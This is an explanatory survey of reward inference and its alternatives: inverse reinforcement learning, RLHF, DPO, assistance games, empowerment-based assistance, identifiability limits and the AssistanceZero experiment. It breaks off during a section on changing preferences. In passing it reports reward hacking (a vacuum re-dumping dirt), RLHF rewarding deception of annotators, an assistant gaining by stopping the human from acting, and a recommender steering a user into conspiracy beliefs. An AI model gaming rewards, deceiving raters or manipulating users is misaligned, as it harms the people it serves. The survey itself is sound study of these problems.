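# Alternatives to reward inference for aligning AI agents with human goals

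## What is reward inference, and what would it mean to do without it?

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants, as a numerical score, from their actions, choices or ratings. To make an AI agent helpful, engineers commonly estimate this score and then train the agent to maximize it. A smaller line of research skips the estimate. Its best-developed branch trains assistants to increase a person's ability to reach many different goals, whichever of them the person has.

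For example, a woman might be walking across a storeroom full of crates that are too heavy for her to lift. A robot can push the crates and has to decide which one to move. Its sensors give it her position and the position of every crate, but no information about where she is going. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulates this problem on a grid, with blocks in place of crates.

### States, actions and value

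The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a score by trial and error. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which in this example means the positions of the woman, the robot and the crates. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as taking a step or pushing a crate. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function gives each state or action a single number, and training pushes the agent to make its total reward as large as possible.

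Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, does this: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards:

V = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Suppose the woman gets a reward of 1 for reaching the east door and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.9. With a clear path of five steps, her position is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If a crate forces a ten-step detour, it is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Moving the crate is therefore worth about 0.24 to her. A robot with her reward function could learn this through ordinary training.

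The storeroom robot doesn't have the woman's reward function, and writing one by hand is harder than it looks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. Similarly, if the storeroom robot earned a point for each crate it cleared from the woman's path, it could earn more by dragging a crate back and clearing it again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to construct that function. Because of these difficulties, researchers turned to learning the reward from people.

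### Three ways to infer a reward

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure for robots. Engineers collect demonstrations, each a sequence of states and actions. They choose a family of reward functions with adjustable parameters and tune the parameters until the reward explains the demonstrations as well as possible. Then they train a policy on the resulting reward function.

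Ng and Russell argued for inferring a person's reward function rather than copying the person, because a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, repeats this argument. In the storeroom, there is a simpler reason. The woman can't move crates, so the robot has no crate-moving to copy, but her route carries information about her destination. The robot must then use that information to help her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from someone's mornings that the person wants coffee. The robot should act on the person's desire for coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

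Any such inference needs an assumption that connects wants to behaviour. Perfect optimality is too strict, because a single wrong turn would then rule out the woman's true destination. The usual replacement is the Boltzmann-rational choice rule, under which people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, in its simplest form, as

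P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where c is the option the person takes, r(c) is what that option is worth to her, and the sum runs over all the options she had. The number β measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random; as β grows without limit she never errs.

Suppose the woman comes to a fork. The right-hand passage reaches the east door in five steps and the west door in ten, and the left-hand passage does the reverse. She goes right. If she wants the east door, going right was worth 0.59 to her and going left 0.35; if she wants the west door, the values are swapped. A robot that began with even odds and assumes β = 10 now gives the east door a probability of 92 per cent. One that began with the same odds but assumes β = 1 gives it 56 per cent. The two estimates differ only because the robots make different assumptions about how reliably she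 picks the better route. When the candidates are a short list of destinations, as here, researchers call this goal inference; reward inference proper considers reward functions of any shape.

Jeon and colleagues showed that the rule applies to many kinds of behaviour. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is a choice between what it was about to do and doing nothing more, so that too is evidence about reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative to the rule. In these models, people maximise a value that fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The paper also argues that human motivation doesn't reduce entirely to preferences or utility functions. Ng and Russell had already raised the separate difficulty that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so behaviour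 may never be enough to identify the reward.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of demonstrations. They showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. It assigned a reward to each moment, added up the rewards over each clip, and converted the two totals into a probability that a person would prefer one clip to the other. The conversion used the Boltzmann rule with β fixed at 1 and assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answered at random. Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards, and people compared new clips of its behaviour. In 2017, about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The people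 comparing clips had to recognise a good backflip, but they did not need to perform one or steer the robot through it.

The same design, applied to text, became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the currently dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals or values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state, the response as the action, and the language model as the policy. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model is trained to produce responses that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour, because the model may otherwise drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

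Demonstrations and comparisons both treat the person as a source of data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model the person and the robot as players in one game, which later papers call an assistance game. The game starts with a random state and a random parameter θ, which fixes the reward function. Only the person observes θ, but both players know the distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both act, see each other's actions, and receive the person's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ.

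Because the person gains when the robot learns, she has a reason to teach it, and teaching can look like bad behaviour. In the paper's example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples. A robot that assumed she was an expert working in isolation, and that began by treating every preference as equally likely, would conclude that she cares mostly about staples and make 90 of them, for a joint total of about 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will conclude that she values them equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains more than 4 on the robot's. In the storeroom, the equivalent might be an exaggerated detour towards the right door to teach the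 robot.

The assistance game is the most general of these models. Christiano and colleagues describe their own method as a case of it in which the human's only move is to state a preference. The model is still in use. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which human and robot take turns, and stresses that what the robot can learn from an action depends on the human's entire policy. For example, the robot learns little from seeing her step to the right if she would have done so whatever she wanted.

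### Skipping the reward model, or changing the target

Researchers use phrases like "without rewards" for two different things, and the first is a shortcut in training. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the RLHF objective, penalty included, has a known solution. The best policy multiplies the earlier model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

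r = τ · log(new probability / earlier probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. So we can adjust the language model directly until these log-ratios predict the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The method still relies on the idea of a reward, though. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes a single hidden score behind each person's preferences and a Boltzmann link between scores and choices. Other methods relax some of these assumptions. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) assumes that people judge behaviour by regret, roughly how far it falls short of the best available, and also trains a policy without reinforcement learning. Some methods that Liu and colleagues survey drop the hidden score and work directly with preference probabilities. All of these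 methods still fit people's preferences, so leaving out the reward model doesn't help if annotators' choices are a poor guide to what they want.

The more radical proposal is to aim at something other than preferences, which is what "doing without reward inference" means from here on. Du and colleagues proposed that the robot increase a person's control over her surroundings. In their example, a robot operates several doors for someone whose destination it doesn't know. One door is too small for her, and two others lead to the same place, so the robot does best to open just one door to each place she could actually go. Their second motive applies even when the robot has correctly inferred the person's goal. If she wants to get down a blocked hallway, the robot could either clear the hallway or pick her up and carry her. A reward for arrival alone would be the same for both, or higher for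 whichever is faster. A measure of what she can do for herself gives the robot a reason to clear the hallway.

Such a measure needs a unit, and the usual one comes from information theory. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's action, S is the state that follows, and H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the person has two buttons and presses each equally often. If the buttons lead to different rooms, an observer who hasn't seen the press has one bit of uncertainty about the room, and an observer who has seen it has none, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If both buttons lead to the same room, the room is known before the press, so the mutual information is 0 bits. It is also 0 if each button leads to one of the two rooms at random, because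 the person's choice of button doesn't affect which room they end up in. If each button leads to its own room nine times in ten and to the other room otherwise, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

In this literature, a person's empowerment is the largest mutual information she could create between her actions and later states. In the storeroom example, a woman with crates on every side has 0 bits of influence over where she will stand next, because every step leaves her where she is. Once the robot moves one crate, she can stay or leave, which gives her up to 1 bit.

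An agent that learns to empower someone still maximises a reward signal. Du and colleagues' method adds a reward that engineers write by hand for general matters, such as avoiding collisions, to a weighted estimate of the person's empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) also trains its assistant with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its reward is an estimate of log(p/q), where p is the probability of a later state given what the person did, and q is the probability of that state when her action is unknown. In the two-button example, with logarithms to base 2, this is log(1/0.5) = 1 when the rooms differ and log(1/1) = 0 when they don't. The reward depends only on the person's influence, not on any estimate of her wishes. The method does need a record of her actions, which may be hard to obtain in practice, according to the paper.

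After the woman turns right at the fork, the robot that infers her goal with β = 10 has good reason to work almost entirely on clearing the way to the east door, and it will serve her badly in the 8 per cent of cases in which she wanted the west door. The empowering robot earns reward for keeping both ways open, so it may spend time on a crate that she didn't need moved.

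## Can a person's reward be recovered from what they do?

A person's behaviour is almost always consistent with more than one reward function, so a robot can recover her reward only by making assumptions beyond what it observes. This is true even if the robot knows how reliably she chooses what she wants. If it doesn't know this, it also has trouble telling her preferences from her mistakes.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

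The simplest example of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell pointed out is a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. A robot that assumes only that people behave optimally can never rule out this reward.

Less trivial cases come from a construction called potential shaping. Take any reward function R, pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define

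R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it. Suppose the woman in the storeroom passes a coffee machine on her way to the east door, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 beside the machine and 0 everywhere else. Under the new reward, she earns 9 for reaching the machine and loses 10 when she leaves it one step later. A loss of 10 one step later is worth 9 at the moment she arrives, so the visit adds nothing to her total. Staying doesn't pay either, because each further step beside the machine costs 1 and the discounted sum of those costs is also 9. So she may love the machine and hate leaving it, or she may not care about it at all. No amount of watching her in this storeroom can tell the robot which.

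*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a person's reward, even when the data are unlimited. Besides potential shaping, it describes moving reward between the possible results of an action with a random outcome. Suppose the storeroom has a faulty lift that takes the woman to the first or the second floor with equal odds. Rewards of 1 for each floor average to 1, as do rewards of 5 and −3, or −3 and 5. Her decision to take the lift depends only on the average, so it can't show which floor she prefers.

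If she is Boltzmann-rational and the robot knows β, her policy determines her reward except for potential shaping and this kind of redistribution. If she is perfectly optimal, much more ambiguity remains, because her behaviour fits any reward that makes the same actions best. Mistakes reduce the ambiguity because how often she takes the worse route shows how much worse it is for her. They also help when people compare clips of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons with Boltzmann errors can determine the reward of every possible step, while error-free comparisons reveal only which clip is better, not by how much. They caution that this depends heavily on the errors having exactly the Boltzmann form.

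Often the ambiguity does no harm. The same routes are best for the woman whether or not she loves the coffee machine, so a robot that optimises either reward will do the same thing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. If the data really come from a Boltzmann-rational person, all the rewards that fit them rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Data from a perfectly optimal person give a weaker guarantee. If the person sometimes takes each of their optimal actions, the fitting rewards agree about which policies are best but can disagree about the order of the others. That could matter if the robot's training doesn't find the best policy.

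The guarantee fails when the environment changes. Suppose someone repairs the lift so that it always goes to the second floor. A ride is now worth 1, −3 or 5 to the woman, depending on which of the three rewards is true, and her earlier behaviour fits all three equally well. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they put all policies in the same order, to 1, the maximum. They show that if an action's effects change in even one state, rewards that fitted the old behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions affect what happens.

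These are worst cases. A learning algorithm might happen to settle on a sensible reward, and the lift example depends on letting the reward vary with an action's result as well as the action itself. Still, an assistant is more exposed to the problem than a robot that only imitates people. When it pushes crates or repairs lifts, it changes what the woman's actions lead to, so it must apply its estimate of her reward to circumstances different from those in which it formed the estimate.

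### When the person's mistakes are unknown too

All of this assumes the robot knows how a person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and errors. They suppose the robot already knows her policy π perfectly and can predict everything she will do. The robot then has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

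Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

A man who buys a slice of cake every day may like cake and act sensibly. He may instead dislike cake and be self-defeating, always picking what is worst for him. Or he may have no preferences and buy cake mechanically. All three explanations fit every purchase he has made. Watching him in other shops doesn't help, because the sensible man who likes cake and the self-defeating man who dislikes it react identically to a price rise or a new bakery. Formally, if we define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), then the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). Asking him doesn't help either, because his answers are part of his behaviour,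 and a thoroughly self-defeating man who dislikes cake would say that he likes it.

This ambiguity matters because an assistant would have to bring him cake if the first explanation is right and keep it away from him if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann quantify the risk with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards. An agent's regret is the gap between the value it achieves and the best value possible. For any policy the agent follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

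Occam's razor can't separate a man's reward function from its exact opposite, even though the self-defeating cake-buyer seems a needlessly elaborate theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the man's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate his policy, because applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs come very close to this limit. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that follows the man's policy whatever the reward is. Another combines a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. And whatever the true pair is, reversing both halves of it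 adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

The true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to include the size of each of the man's biases as well as his policy. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments, but they prove their results about absurd and reversed pairs. The proof assumes a programming language that can express simple operations such as negation briefly.

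People still judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no one could have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. In the case of the cake-buyer, assuming that people rarely set out to make themselves worse off is enough to rule out the thoroughly self-defeating man. But it doesn't settle whether an ordinary man who likes cake would, on balance, prefer help eating less of it.

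A milder form of the problem remains even if we accept the Boltzmann rule. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. With two options, the rule becomes

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·d))

where d is how much more tea is worth to her than coffee. Solving for the exponent gives β·d = ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. Her choices fix this product and nothing else. She may be fairly unreliable with a mild preference (β = 1 and d = 1), or very unreliable with a strong one (β = 0.1 and d = 10), and the two fit equally well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about behaviour over many steps: that 2026 paper shows that a change in the person's reliability is equivalent to a rescaled reward.

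If the robot only has to decide which drink to bring, it should bring tea in both cases. The difference matters when the robot has to weigh tea against something else. Suppose she also picks a quiet office over a noisy one 88 per cent of the time, which makes the product about 2. If β is 1 for both choices, the office matters twice as much to her as the drink. But if she chooses her drink half asleep, with β at 0.1, and her office when alert, with β at 1, the drink matters five times as much as the office.

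### Wrong models of the person

In practice, engineers choose a model of the person and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable, and the answer depends on the kind of error.

The assumption that people behave optimally tolerates no error, but the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β. If the robot has the wrong β, the reward it infers is off by a constant factor, which doesn't change the order of policies. This theorem applies to a robot that knows the whole policy and is free to rescale the reward. At the fork in the storeroom, the robot had seen only one choice and the size of the reward for reaching a door was fixed in advance, so its guess about β moved its confidence in the east door from 56 to 92 per cent.

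The Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β if the robot is to rank all policies correctly. If the robot needs only the best policies, the person need only take every action some of the time and the best action most often. Many imperfect people might meet this condition in simple tasks, but that is less plausible where they make the same mistake repeatedly.

Mistakes about how people discount the future are more damaging. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a small present today or a large one in ten days. If she discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day, the large present must be worth about 2.9 times as much to her as the small one, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that it is worth only 1.1 times as much. If the robot can then give her either two small presents or one large one right away, it will pick the two small ones, although she would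 prefer the large one. Skalse and Abate showed that even a mild error in the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite extensive evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor, although most inference methods assume they do.

The same is true of mistakes about how the environment works. If the woman walks up to a locked door because she doesn't know it is locked, a robot that knows it is locked and assumes she does too may conclude that she likes standing in front of locked doors.

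Skalse and Abate also studied small errors of any kind, such as those that arise when a robot estimates a policy from a limited number of observations. They found that in any model where behaviour varies smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that are almost as far apart as possible. For example, a person who picks tea 50.1 per cent of the time behaves almost the same as one who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time, but has the opposite preference. The proof relies on cases like this, where the reward is close to zero, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such rewards may be unlikely. But choices near fifty-fifty can also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses very unreliably, which is a reason not to dismiss these cases too quickly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a related result for settings where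 actions vary continuously, such as steering, in which arbitrarily small errors in the model of the person can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

Goal inference can also fail when the person's goal isn't among the candidates the robot considers. That goal never receives any probability, so the robot may become confident in a goal the person doesn't have. In 2020, Du and colleagues tested this in their grid simulation by surrounding a simulated human with four blocks, one on each side. The simulated human reached the goal every time when one of the robot's two candidate goals was right, and 55 per cent of the time when neither was.

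The failures followed a pattern in which the robot pushed a block onto the true goal, and the simulated human walked up to the block and waited beside it. Because the simulated human had stopped moving, the robot received no more evidence, and the two remained stuck until time ran out. Expanding the list of candidates to include every square didn't solve the problem. The success rate was then 50 per cent, because the robot stayed too uncertain to avoid getting stuck in the same way.

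### Narrowing the set of rewards

Watching the person in more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose the faulty lift starts going to the second floor 70 per cent of the time. A ride is then worth 1 to the woman if both floors are worth 1 to her, −0.6 if they are worth 5 and −3, and 2.6 if they are worth −3 and 5. The robot can now work out which of the three is right from how readily she takes the lift. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources always reduces the ambiguity when each source resolves some ambiguity that the other does not. But most kinds of data from a single environment leave much the same ambiguity, so the researchers suggest collecting data from several environments.

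*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses how to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour in a set of environments with different dynamics. Part of the analysis doesn't require the expert to follow the assumed model exactly, only that some reward close to the true one explains the behaviour in all of these environments. This condition is more realistic, but it can still fail. For example, if the robot assumes the wrong discount factor, the reward that best explains a person's behaviour may be far from her true one.

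Observing the cake-buyer in more environments doesn't help, because both explanations of his behaviour predict the same actions in every environment. The robot has to assume something about his planner or learn it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several studies in which explicitly modelling people's errors improved reward inference. Researchers have modelled people who discount the future inconsistently or are sensitive to risk, for example, but such models cover only the biases that someone has thought to include.

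Others try to learn the planner from data, as in *Supervised Reward Inference*. Its guarantees assume that the people in the training demonstrations behave in the same way as the person the robot will later observe. Someone must also label the demonstrations with what those people wanted. Labeling brings back the normative assumptions at an earlier stage, but they may be more manageable there, since it may be easier to establish what a few volunteers wanted in a set task than to write down a theory of human error.

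### Keeping the uncertainty and asking

In an assistance game, a robot can keep a probability for each candidate reward instead of settling on one. It can then choose the action that does best on average across those candidates, which is sometimes to ask the person a question.

Suppose a crate blocks the short route to each of the storeroom's two doors, and the robot has time to move only one. Moving the right crate leaves the woman the five-step walk, worth 0.59 as before, and moving the wrong one leaves her the ten-step detour, worth 0.35. Asking her takes one step and always leads to the right crate, so it is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If the robot assumed β = 1 at the fork, it is 56 per cent sure of the east door and can expect 0.48 from acting at once, so it should ask. If it assumed β = 10, it is 92 per cent sure and can expect 0.57, so it should act. A robot that overestimates how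 reliably she chooses will therefore skip a question it should ask.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives an assistant little incentive to ask clarifying questions, because a question rarely looks like the best response when an annotator rates it on its own. Training also rewards deception when it leads annotators to approve unhelpful behaviour. In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on what the person wants rather than on her approval, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving her.

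This reply is limited because the robot can be uncertain only among the rewards it considers possible, and it still needs a model of the person to interpret her answers. Planning under uncertainty about someone else's goal is also computationally hard, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible goals.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A human player and an assistant share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each of which holds one of ten block types, counting air. Only the human can see the plan of the house to build, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns the pair one point, and each incorrect one loses them one. Some useful work, such as digging out the foundation,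 requires little knowledge of the plan, while decorating the house requires a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It failed because most of the assistant's early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. With the best of many variants, it built about 7 per cent of the house. That variant gave the assistant points only for its own actions, which they warn could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

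Their method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires the result and reward of each move, and here both depend on the hidden plan. So a neural network learns to predict which type of block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of each possible action, and it averages the reward over the houses the human might be building. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house in the same test in which the best PPO variant built 7 per cent. It also reduced the number of blocks the simulated human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

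Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person to use as the simulated human. Two came from reinforcement learning and aimed to build the house as efficiently as possible, one of them with added randomness that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five real people, and the other three combined imitation with planning. The reinforcement-learning models predicted real people's actions badly. The approximately Boltzmann-rational one finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with the two reinforcement-learning models also performed worst overall when paired with the full range of simulated humans. This is direct evidence that the choice of model matters, although it concerns only one approximation of the Boltzmann rule in one game.

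For the main comparison, they trained the assistant with a simulated human that combined imitation and planning. One alternative predicted what the human would do next and did it for them, like an autocomplete tool. Another started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the supervised stage of language model training that precedes human feedback. Sixteen people then tried three assistants, one of them a human expert. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each assistant.

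| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated human | Share of house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from 16 people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete-style | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The real participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. When a participant broke one or two blocks that the assistant had misplaced, it broke the other misplaced blocks itself.

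The experiment doesn't show that assistance games outperform reinforcement learning from human feedback, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run the full version of that method. They explain that it would require people to judge single actions, such as a step to the left, whose usefulness is hard to assess in isolation. The experiment is also consistent with the impossibility results, because it supplies the assumptions that those results show are needed. The assistant knew how a plan translates into points, it had trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, and its simulated human was based partly on recordings of real players. The participants had a fixed plan in front of them and no reason to change their minds. Under those conditions, the assistant gave useful help despite the enormous number of possible goals.

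*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) reviews household robots that have to decide for themselves what needs doing. According to the review, methods that infer the person's current goal need a complete list of possible goals and labelled examples of past behaviour. They also can't act until the evidence clearly favours one goal, and by then there may be little left to help with. For example, a robot that has to wait for the person to start making coffee can't have it ready at eight in the morning. An alternative is to predict people's next actions directly from their routines, but this loses information about what the actions are for.

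Patel and Chernova also criticise how researchers test these robots, because most tests use recorded data or a simulated human who behaves the same way whatever the robot does. They instead used a language model to simulate a human who adapts to the robot's actions. Earlier methods then performed far worse, and some created more work than they saved. Their own method, GAP, which learns from observation to anticipate a person's goals, did much better. Inferring goals therefore remains a serious alternative to methods that don't infer them, though this test used a simulated person rather than a real one.

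## Would one reward function be the right target even if it were known?

Suppose a robot knew a person's reward function exactly, without having to infer it from her behaviour. Critics give four reasons why maximising it could still serve her badly. Some tasks can't be expressed as a reward function. Her preferences may change, and the robot itself may change them. The reward function that engineers end up with may leave out things she cares about. And she may hold values that she can't weigh on a single scale.

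### Tasks that a reward can't express

Reinforcement learning often relies on the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, and proves that there are some tasks no such reward can express.

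Suppose the storeroom robot drives down one aisle and then another. The woman doesn't mind which side it keeps to, but she wants it to keep to the same side in both aisles so that she knows where to walk. The robot's state is its position, which is the same at the start of the second aisle whichever side it took in the first. For left-left to beat left-right, keeping left in the second aisle must earn more than keeping right, but for right-right to beat right-left it must earn less, so no reward can do both. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

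Such tasks aren't rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that made exactly the acceptable policies optimal. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for an assistant that keeps rearranging its environment.

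If only one policy is acceptable, and it needs no memory or randomness, there is always a reward function that makes it optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by assigning +1 to each action that follows the policy and −1 to any other. This doesn't help much, because engineers who can write that reward function already know what the agent should do.

The usual reply is to add more to the state. If the robot's state includes the side it took in the first aisle, a reward of 1 for matching that side solves the problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and shows that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

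The first four conditions come from classical decision theory. Completeness means that, for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Continuity means that if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The fifth condition concerns time. Adding the same first step t to two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The value of a history then takes the form

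u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where h is whatever follows the step. The discount factor can differ from step to step. The two-aisle task breaks the fifth condition, because the first turn reverses the order of the two endings, and multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can't reverse its sign.

A sensible goal can also violate independence. Suppose the robot should deliver as many crates as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. A careful route delivers 5 crates and breaks none, and a fast route delivers 10 but breaks 2, so the careful route is better. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the storeroom stays shut and nothing moves. The fast route then averages 5 deliveries and one breakage, which is within the limit, while the careful route averages only 2.5 deliveries, so the fast route is better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example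 to show that goals with a limit on a second quantity don't always satisfy their conditions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for several classes of task, including those with multiple objectives and those sensitive to risk.

This objection is therefore mostly a problem of how engineers describe the state, and they can often fix it. But the more a reward can express, the harder it is to infer. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out, letting utility depend on the whole history makes it even harder to rule out absurd explanations like those that fitted the cake-buyer's behavior.

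### Preferences that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A single fixed reward function can't represent both requests, and it isn't obvious which one the assistant should follow.

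In their model, each moment has an ordinary state s and a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects the person's judgement, such as her beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The assistant's action a can change both:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

is the probability that the next state is s′ and the person's next cognitive state is θ′. The researchers call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have.

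In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values being shown more at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made at the time of the action, three steps of conspiracy theories give it −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. It therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he didn't want that. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this objective, because they usually count each click as reward when it happens.

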